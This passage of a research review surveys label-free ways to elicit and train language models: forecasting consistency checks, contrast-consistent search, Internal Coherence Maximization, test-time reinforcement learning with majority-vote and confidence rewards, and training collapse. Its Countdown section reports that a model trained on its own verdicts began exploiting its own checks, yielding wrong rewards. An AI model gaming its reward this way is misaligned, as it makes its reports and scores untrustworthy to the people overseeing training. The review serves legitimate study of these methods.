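|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100% | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
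| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| All ten combined | no | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Someone who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten tests. The test with the highest correlation on platform questions requires the chance of two events both happening to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second if the first happens. This forecaster fails it, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. To pass honestly, a model needs some idea of how the events are connected. For example, it might forecast a 60% chance that a party wins an election, a 50% chance that it raises taxes if it wins, and a 30%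 chance of both.

For comparison, the correlation between a model's Brier score and its error rate on MMLU exam questions was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations for the ten rules combined were only a little higher. (A second measure, based on statistical tests instead of bets, gave 0.85 and 0.66.) The two conditional rules had much higher correlations, but they are the best of ten on a small group of forecasters, so some of their lead is probably luck. Paleka and colleagues also left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, and they acknowledge that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

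Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts with the trader's corrected prices. The new forecasts did better on the rules used for the correction, but not reliably on other rules or on the Brier score. In the 70% and 45% example, moving the forecasts to 63% and 37% removes the contradiction, but if the event really had a 90% chance, it also makes the first forecast less accurate.

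They also published 3,000 tests built on questions that resolve by the end of 2028. A developer can run these tests today, years before anyone can calculate a Brier score on those questions.

### Searching a model's internal state for truth

If true answers obey logical rules, a developer might be able to find them by looking for answers that do. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried this with the rule about negation. They reasoned that a model trained to imitate human text may write something false even though its internal state contains information about what is true.

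Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two copies of every question. For "Are cats mammals?", one copy ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". The model processes both, and CCS records the internal state that each produces. It subtracts the average state of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and does the same for "No", so that the final word no longer tells them apart. A small probe then converts each state into a probability that the statement is true. If *p* is the probability for the "Yes" copy and *q* the one for the "No" copy, training adjusts the probe to reduce this loss:

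(*p* − (1 − *q*))² + min(*p*, *q*)²

The first part of the loss penalises contradictions. A probe that always output 50% would make this part zero, so the second part penalises a lack of confidence. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, and 0 for 1 and 0.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also tested CCS with wrongly answered questions placed before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80% to 71%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%.

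The results depend a little on labels. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate. They do describe a way to decide without labels in principle. They also made the two possible answers equally common in each set of questions, which a developer without labels can't do.

### Other features obey the same rules

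*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can satisfy CCS without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of words. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" copy a probability of 1 and the "No" copy 0 when the number is even, and do the opposite when it is odd. Its outputs are always consistent and confident, so its loss is zero.

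The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training would find them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, several of them with Chinchilla. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

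Real datasets are unlikely to contain anything so odd, so the researchers next added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In a subtler version, the researchers wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answers on questions about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting point.

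They also compared CCS with a standard method that uses no logical rule and finds the direction in which the paired states differ most. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would explain. The negation rule therefore probably had little effect on CCS's answers, and CCS mostly finds whatever feature stands out.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem, even if they used more logical rules. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Those beliefs can be just as consistent as true ones, so adding rules won't necessarily distinguish them from the truth.

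### Internal Coherence Maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues also require that a model be able to predict each label from all the others. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a whole dataset this way. The developer then trains the model on those labels or shows them to it as examples.

To calculate mutual predictability, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities. The full score of a set of labels is:

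*U* = α × *P* − *I*

Here *P* is the mutual predictability, *I* is the number of contradictions, and α is the weight given to predictability. A contradiction is a violation of a simple logical rule. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and response A can't be better than response B if B is better than A.

Without the second term, giving every item the same label could score highest. Suppose 100 examples have the correct labels, and the model gives each hidden label a probability of 80%. The logarithms add up to about −22. If all 100 labels are "True", the model sees 99 examples of "True" and might give each hidden label 99%, so the total rises to about −1 even though the labels are useless. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical rules, the same-label solution almost always appeared on comparisons between two responses, but it was rare on true-or-false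 questions about common misconceptions.

They illustrate the two terms with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

There are 16 ways to label these true or false. The logical rules require exactly one of the first two claims and exactly one of the last two to be true, which leaves four. Two of those mix the concepts, for example by approving of both honesty and cheating, so the labels don't predict each other well. The other two are opposites and equally free of contradictions. Only the model's existing understanding of "harmless" distinguishes them, and it makes claims 2 and 4 the more likely pair. The logical rules exclude some bad labellings, but most of the information comes from pretraining.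 Wen and colleagues likewise consider mutual predictability the more important term.

### How the search works

With two possible labels for each of 1,000 examples, there are far too many combinations to try, so ICM builds up a good set step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or one that it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
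3. If the new label causes a contradiction, it tries the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and keeps the one with the highest score. This can overturn an old label as well as the new one.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, with a probability of exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the change in the score and *T* is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on.

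ICM can escape a poor start because it accepts some changes that lower the score early in the search. With the published settings, it keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step, but only about 2% at the thousandth. It needed two to four steps per example on average, and it still worked fairly well when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong.

### Comparison with human and ground-truth labels

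The tests used Meta's Llama 3.1 models before any post-training. The models judged whether solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K were correct, and they judged claims about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. In Alpaca, they chose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and in the last task they guessed which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives test accuracy after the models learned from each kind of label.

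| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Blog author | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

The reference labels are the ground truth for every task except Alpaca, where they are one person's opinion of each pair. ICM came within about a point of the ground truth on the other three tasks. On Alpaca, where the test compared answers with the majority view of four people, it beat the single human opinions. People shown the blog posts guessed the author's sex correctly only 60% of the time, so human judgements would have been a poor substitute for the true labels on that task.

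Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. A variant of ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on those labels scored the assistant during reinforcement learning. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, perhaps because people label those last two subjects more accurately. Another Anthropic reward model graded both assistants, so the comparison reflects that model's scores rather than users' preferences.

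Human labels had a clearer advantage when Wen and colleagues tested the reward models themselves. With 5,000 pairs and Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels produced the more accurate reward model on average. On two difficult sets of questions, where most of the reward models did little better than chance, the one trained on human labels reached 66% accuracy.

ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't already associate with the task. To show this, Wen and colleagues made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the unlabelled poems indicated that preference.

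The errors in ICM's labels may be hard to find. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's labels with ground-truth labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, and the model did better with ICM's. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, the wrong labels are mistakes that the model would tend to repeat.

### Why coherent labels might be right

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why ICM and related methods work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours and treats it as a form of regularisation, a preference for simple explanations meant to avoid fitting accidents in the data. A set of labels counts as simple if the pretrained model assigns it high probability, because describing it then takes little information beyond what the model has learned. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the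 best practical standard of simplicity because it has learned from the largest available sample.

This explains how ICM can do well on school mathematics, where pretraining text mostly agrees with the answer key. There is less reason to expect it to do well on misconceptions, because the false labels may be the simpler ones if many people wrote the same false claim.

### Replications and cheaper methods

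Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, could not reproduce the ICM results on the two tasks they tried, although one of them had co-written the original paper. They used the published code and confirmed their settings with the original team. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell sharply to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then slowly declined to about 60%. They would have needed to use their labels to find the peak of each run and stop there. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

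They then tested simpler methods on the same tasks. On Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label worked almost as well as showing it correctly labelled examples. Apparently the examples only show what kind of answer is expected, and the model can already choose between answers. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Bootstrapping closed most of that gap. In this method, the model labels some examples, which it is then shown in the next round.

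The original comparison also made untrained models look weaker than they are. Its prompts ended in an unnecessary space, after which Llama models tend to predict a number instead of a word. In the replication, the model's accuracy on the blog posts without any examples was about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original, which left much less room for ICM to improve on it.

Part of the 90.9% on TruthfulQA may come from the answer key, which would be a more serious flaw. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the consistency rule for this dataset groups answers that have the same ground-truth label. If the model correctly labels one answer in a group as false, the rule makes it label the others false too, including some that it couldn't have classified correctly alone.

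ICM is also slow. Every step requires a new prediction for each example already labelled, so doubling the dataset takes about four times as much computation. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model took hours on four of Nvidia's H200 processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Ground-truth labels still had one clear advantage over the simple methods: with more than ten times as many training examples, their accuracy rose by about 10 points, whereas most of the simple methods gained nothing or got worse.

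Other groups have had better results with ICM. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei used it to label moral judgements in three datasets with four models, and it beat both the untrained models and chatbots. *Internal Coherence Maximization*, a reimplementation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports that training on ICM's output improved mathematical reasoning more than a method that used labels. Neither result rules out that a method using less compute would have done as well.

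### Harder tests

All these datasets are unusually convenient because about half the examples are true, every question has an answer, and no other feature stands out more than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack one or another of these properties. They tested several methods, including CCS and bootstrapping. They did not test ICM, but they cite evidence that bootstrapping produces labels of similar accuracy.

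To test competing features, they gave the model one right and one wrong solution to each mathematics problem and changed one at random, either by having a character in the prompt agree with it or by adding punctuation or changing its tense. Performance fell most for the features that stood out most. They also used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact that were labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods sorted these statements by political leaning even when prompted about accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted something close to this, and it happened with real statements and no planted words.

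The second set of tests changed the balance of examples. A company that wants to detect malicious commands on its computers will have collected mostly safe ones, so Canavan and colleagues used training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. When all of them are safe, the largest difference between the examples has to be something other than safety. The third set of tests mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would give confident predictions for the problems and uncertain ones for the opinions.

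No method reliably did well on any of the three challenges. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining several label-free predictors, in the hope that at least one was predicting the truth, and adding labels from a much easier task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger. Both ideas helped in some cases, but neither solved the problem.

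## Training a model on its own agreement

A developer with unlabelled questions can also reward a model directly for agreeing with itself, without searching for a consistent set of labels. Some researchers have reported gains almost as large as those from training with true answers, but others have seen the same kind of training end with a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

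In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the same questions that will test it, without the answers. For each question, a round of training has four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
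4. Training makes the solutions with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

The last step uses the same calculation that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero. If all 32 solutions match the pseudo-label, none of them scores above average, and training on that question no longer changes the model.

Zuo and colleagues repeated this 80 times for the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the model improved almost as fast as when they trained it on the true answers to the same problems.

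The trained model also did better than the original model's majority vote. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), single solutions from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 of the original model's solutions. (He and colleagues list this comparison under AIME 2024, but the 68.1% is the AMC score in *TTRL*.) This is possible because each round of training uses a new vote. Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others, so a vote that was wrong at the start can later be right.

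### Right rewards from wrong votes

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME, its majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as true answers would have given. This happened because the model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them also differed from the wrong majority answer. For example, if the right answer is 204, the majority answer is 113, and one solution answers 87, that solution gets a reward of 0, as it should. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

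The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are. When a question's label is wrong, training makes only wrong solutions more probable, and any right solution gets a 0. The only correct rewards on such a question are the 0s given to wrong answers that differ from the label. These become rarer as the model's answers converge, and if all the solutions agree on a wrong answer, every reward for that question is wrong.

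Wrong answers match each other more often on multiple-choice questions, because there are only a few to choose from. This may explain the poor results on GPQA, where TTRL added an average of 2.4 percentage points across six models, compared with about 15 on AIME. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points on GPQA.

Majority rewards also ignore most of the information in the sample. If 24 of 64 solutions give the answer 12 and 23 give 14, the 23 get the same reward as an answer that appears only once. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the method for this. When a question has several right answers, the vote rewards the most frequent one and discourages the others, a problem that *MS-TTRL* tries to fix.

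### Models other than Qwen

Most experiments with label-free rewards use Alibaba's Qwen models, which may be unusually easy to improve. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues found that some Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards had little or nothing to do with the right answer. Such rewards often failed with other model families. An improvement in a Qwen model therefore doesn't show that the votes contained useful information.

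Zuo and colleagues cite that work as a reason for testing more model families. The table shows accuracy before and after TTRL for some of their models.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
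| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 19.4 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 1.9 → 2.5 | 16.3 → 22.9 | 42.3 → 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

Models other than Qwen also improved, but by less than half as much. On MATH-500, the five Qwen models in the two main sets of results gained 26 points on average and the seven others gained 11. On AIME, the average gains were 17 and 5, and most of the weaker models hardly improved.

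Part of the improvement may not come from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 36% of the medium-difficulty problems in MATH-500 but only 26% of the easiest ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the 3,072-token limit probably cut many of them off. After training, these solutions averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy had risen by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Other researchers, cited by He and colleagues, attribute the early gains from such training to the model learning the right output format.

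He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to match its own majority answers on 32 mathematics problems, selected because the model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. A few of the majority answers used as labels were right in the early steps of training, but none were after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved anyway.

### Fine-tuning on majority answers

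A developer can also use the votes to choose solutions for the model to imitate. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) first taught three Qwen2.5 models to reason at length, using about 1,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Each model then wrote ten solutions to every question in a larger set, and the researchers trained it on the ones that reached the chosen answer. They also made some failed solutions usable by cutting them off once they reached that answer, and removed repetitive solutions.

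They normally chose the solutions using true answers, but in one test they used majority answers instead. The table shows average accuracy for the three models on medical exam questions (MedQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Training | MedQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions only | 49.86 | 75.03 | 62.45 |
| Plus solutions chosen by majority answer | 55.23 | 81.96 | 68.59 |
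| Plus solutions chosen by true answer | 56.12 | 82.21 | 69.16 |

Training on the majority answers raised average accuracy by 6.14 points, about nine tenths of the 6.71-point gain from training on the true answers. Without the rescued solutions and the filter for repetition, majority answers added only 3.85 points.

The method still used some labels, because Zhong and colleagues had removed DeepSeek-R1's wrong solutions to the medical questions by checking them against the true answers. They also tested only Qwen2.5 models and one round of training. With one round, the vote takes place once, before training, so a wrong vote can't influence later votes as it can in TTRL, which takes a new vote after every update.

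### Rewarding confidence

A vote works only if a program can tell whether two answers are the same. Confidence rewards don't have this limitation, because they use the probabilities the model assigned to tokens while writing a solution. He et al. compared four of them. In the formulas, the solution has *n* tokens, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t*, *p*ₜ is the model's probability distribution over all tokens at that position, and *U* is the distribution that gives every token the same probability.

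| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/*n*) × Σ *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*U* ‖ *p*ₜ) |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/*n*) × Σ *H*(*p*ₜ) |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ₜ(*y*ₜ) |
| Probability | the product of all *p*ₜ(*y*ₜ) |

*D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and *H* is the entropy. If only two tokens are possible, an even split gives a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy of 0.69, while a 90:10 split gives 0.51 and 0.33. As the model favours one token more strongly, self-certainty rises and entropy falls, so both rewards increase. Despite its name, trajectory-level entropy is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model wrote.

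Other rewards extend the vote. Co-Reward adds a second vote on a reworded version of the question. EMPO groups replies by meaning and rewards each reply by the size of its group, so the replies don't have to match exactly.

### How training sharpens a model

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards have the same effect, which they call sharpening: training concentrates the model's probability on answers that it already preferred. They show this mathematically for majority voting. In a standard form of reinforcement learning, training looks for the model π that maximises:

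average reward − β × *D*<sub>KL</sub>(π ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets its weight. The exact solution multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>, where *r* is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Replies that match the majority have a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer, one exact update changes it to:

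*p*′ = *p* × *e*<sup>1/β</sup> ÷ (*p* × *e*<sup>1/β</sup> + 1 − *p*)

The update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, which is 2.72 if β is 1. If the majority answer starts with a probability of 40%, its odds are 0.67. One update raises the odds to 1.81, a probability of 64%, and two more raise the probability to 83% and then 93%. The formula doesn't use the true answer, so the probability rises equally fast whether the majority is right or wrong.

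The probability keeps rising only because each update uses the latest version of the model as its reference. If the reference were always the original model, the best solution would stay at 64% no matter how long training continued.

In practice, a fixed reference doesn't help much unless the penalty is large. In their standard runs, He and colleagues used no penalty. Adding one with a β of 0.005 delayed training collapse by only about 40 steps. At that weight, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of *e*²⁰⁰, so it barely limits sharpening.

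### What the convergence proof assumes

He and colleagues state a theorem that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1. In the main text, the theorem assumes only that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. These assumptions are not enough, because a probability can rise forever without converging to 1. For example, it could go from 40% to 50%, 55%, 57.5% and so on, and never pass 60%.

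The proof in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that every training step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the exact update. If that fraction were a tenth, the first step in the example above would raise the probability from 40% to at least about 42.4%. Under this assumption, the steps cannot shrink towards zero unless the probability approaches 1, so the limit must be 1.

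The proof has one inequality reversed. With a β of 1, an exact update reduces the distance to 1 by at most 63%, not at least 63%. Starting from 40%, for example, successive exact updates reduce the distance by 41%, then 53%, then 59%, approaching 63%. The limit is still 1 because the reduction never falls below its starting value. The theorem's convergence rate, *e*<sup>−1/β</sup>, applies only if every step reaches the exact update.

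The assumption that the majority answer never changes is a bigger problem. It held in a test by He and colleagues, who trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per step. The majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share rose from 7 to 15% of the solutions at the start to more than 98% after 50 steps. But their normal runs used only 8 solutions. An answer with a 12.7% share appears at least twice among 8 solutions only about 27% of the time, so the vote would often pick a different answer.

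If the majority answer never changed on any question, training would bring the model's accuracy to that of its original majority vote and leave it there. But TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy far above that level. In another experiment, He and colleagues had the model write 8 solutions to each of 1,024 questions, then trained it 1,024 times on the resulting rewards. The agreement reward reached 100%, while accuracy on three separate tests fell to zero. The theorem can't explain either result because it applies to each question separately, and both results depend on how training on some questions changes the answers to others.

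### When training collapses

Rewarding Qwen3-1.7B-Base for matching its own majority answer initially helped it as much as rewarding it for correct answers did, but its accuracy later fell. He et al. changed the training settings to see whether they could prevent the fall.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer solutions per question | stable for one pass through about 17,000 problems |
| 16 solutions per question | collapse within 220 steps |
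| 32 solutions per question | collapse within 180 steps |
| Mini-batch of 1 instead of 64 | collapse within 20 steps |
| Most stable settings combined | collapse after about 1,000 steps, or four passes |

With a mini-batch of 1, the model changes many times between the vote and the last use of the resulting rewards, so the rewards no longer fit the model's current answers. More surprisingly, sampling more solutions brought collapse sooner, even though it makes the vote more reliable. Most later versions of TTRL try to make the pseudo-labels more reliable, according to *MS-TTRL*, but this may not prevent collapse if the model's most frequent answers are wrong.

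He and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but their results include some exceptions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already been fine-tuned on long reasoning, and more than 80% of its rewards were still correct at the end of its run. Training with self-certainty and a KL penalty didn't collapse either, although self-certainty brought smaller gains than the other rewards. These models might have collapsed in longer runs. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the smaller of two similar models lasted longer.

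The five rewards led to three kinds of failure:

- With majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly.
- With the probability reward, solutions became too short.
- With the two entropy rewards, solutions filled up with repeated text.

The formulas explain the last two. Suppose one solution has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, and another has 50 tokens, each with a probability of 95%. The probability reward is 0.35 for the short solution and 0.08 for the long one, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. The average log-probability is −0.11 for the short solution and −0.05 for the long one, so the long one scores higher. Repeating a phrase is an easy way to add high-probability tokens.

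He et al. suggest that averaging over the length of the solution would probably stop the probability reward from favouring short answers. But the resulting average log-probability is the same as the trajectory-level reward, which led to repetition.

### Training on one problem, or on a few

To see what training does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, with the trajectory-level reward. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

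They then trained the model separately on six problems for which the solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right, but the same two had changed in the first experiment. The model was evidently already close to answering them correctly, so these changes are weak evidence of how the training would affect its answer to an average problem.

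Training on more problems made the model more likely to collapse. He and colleagues trained the model for 600 steps with majority rewards on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It stayed stable on 32 and 128 problems and collapsed on 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 and always did on 512. All runs used the same number of steps and the same batch size, so the larger sets didn't cause collapse by giving the model more practice.

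He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes only the model's answers to those few problems, while training on a large one changes its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the model's KL divergence from the original was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32. A twofold difference seems small for such different outcomes.

The reward calculation suggests another explanation. On 32 problems, the model's solutions soon agreed almost completely. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, training on that problem no longer changes the model. Training on a small set may therefore largely stop having an effect, while a large set still has problems on which the solutions disagree.

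Test-time training may be safer because it usually involves few questions. When He and colleagues trained the model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, it didn't collapse and also improved on AIME 2024. But a developer who wants to use majority votes in place of missing labels would need to train on far more than 128 problems.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

In the puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, (3 + 5) × 7 makes 56. Finding such an expression can take many attempts, but checking one is easy. He and colleagues used 4,000 of these puzzles to train two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, with a reward they call self-verification. The model proposes an expression, then gets a new prompt asking it to check whether the expression uses each number once and equals the target, and it replies "True" or "False".

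The training reward was almost certainly the model's own verdict, and a program with access to the ground truth measured how often that verdict was right. The paper's description is confusing because it says at one point that this program computed the reward scores. If the program had supplied the training reward, every reward would have been right, and the run would have been identical to the comparison run with true rewards. But the paper reports that many of the rewards were wrong around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own checks. It also describes the self-verification score as the training reward in a related test.

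With this reward, both models solved more puzzles than with the trajectory-level reward. Verdict accuracy recovered after the early fall and settled above 50%, while the share of correct expressions kept rising. For true-or-false verdicts, 50% is a low standard, since a model can reach it by always giving the same reply.

The wording of the checking prompt also mattered. Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved with only one of two prompts. The version trained to follow instructions improved with both, from just over 60% of puzzles solved to more than 80%.

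He et al. present the experiment as support for external checks, but the model checked its own answers. The result therefore shows that a model's own verdicts can be a better reward than its confidence when checking is much easier than solving. It doesn't show that those verdicts would work for an essay or a diagnosis, where spotting a mistake may be as hard for the model as avoiding it.

### Using collapse to predict gains from training

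The Model Collapse Step is He and colleagues' indicator of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. It is the number of steps of majority-vote training before fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Most rewards are usually correct at first because of lucky hits. The share of correct rewards can fall below 1% only when nearly all the solutions match a wrong majority vote.

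For the seven Qwen, Llama and OLMo models tested, it predicted gains on AIME 2024 better than the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and its chance in one attempt. That difference means little on multiple-choice tests, where 256 guesses almost always include the right option.

With settings chosen to make the models collapse sooner, three of the seven lasted 14, 19 and 22 steps, and the other four lasted between 112 and 195. Much of the correlation may come from the gap between these two groups. The results are weaker evidence that the method can rank models within a group, such as the two that lasted 19 and 22 steps.

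The seven short runs took 662 steps in total. He and colleagues estimate that these runs used 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for training all seven models with true answers.

They also list the method as needing no ground truth, but in the appendix they calculate reward accuracy using the correct answer to each problem. Without labels, nobody can tell when a model has reached the Model Collapse Step.

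The method still reduces the number of labels needed. The longest run used 195 batches of 32 problems, so 6,240 labelled problems would be enough, compared with about 17,000 for the full training. A developer could probably use only a few hundred labels by checking a sample at each step, because a collapse in which almost every reward is wrong is easy to detect. A version without any labels would need another sign of collapse. The variety of the model's output is an obvious candidate, but He and colleagues found it wasn't enough to predict how well training would go.

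The need for labels matters less when the method is used as intended, to choose a model for reinforcement learning with true answers, because that training requires labels anyway. The Model Collapse Step can then save a developer from training every candidate. A developer without labels can't use it to measure a model's quality or to decide when to stop training on majority votes.
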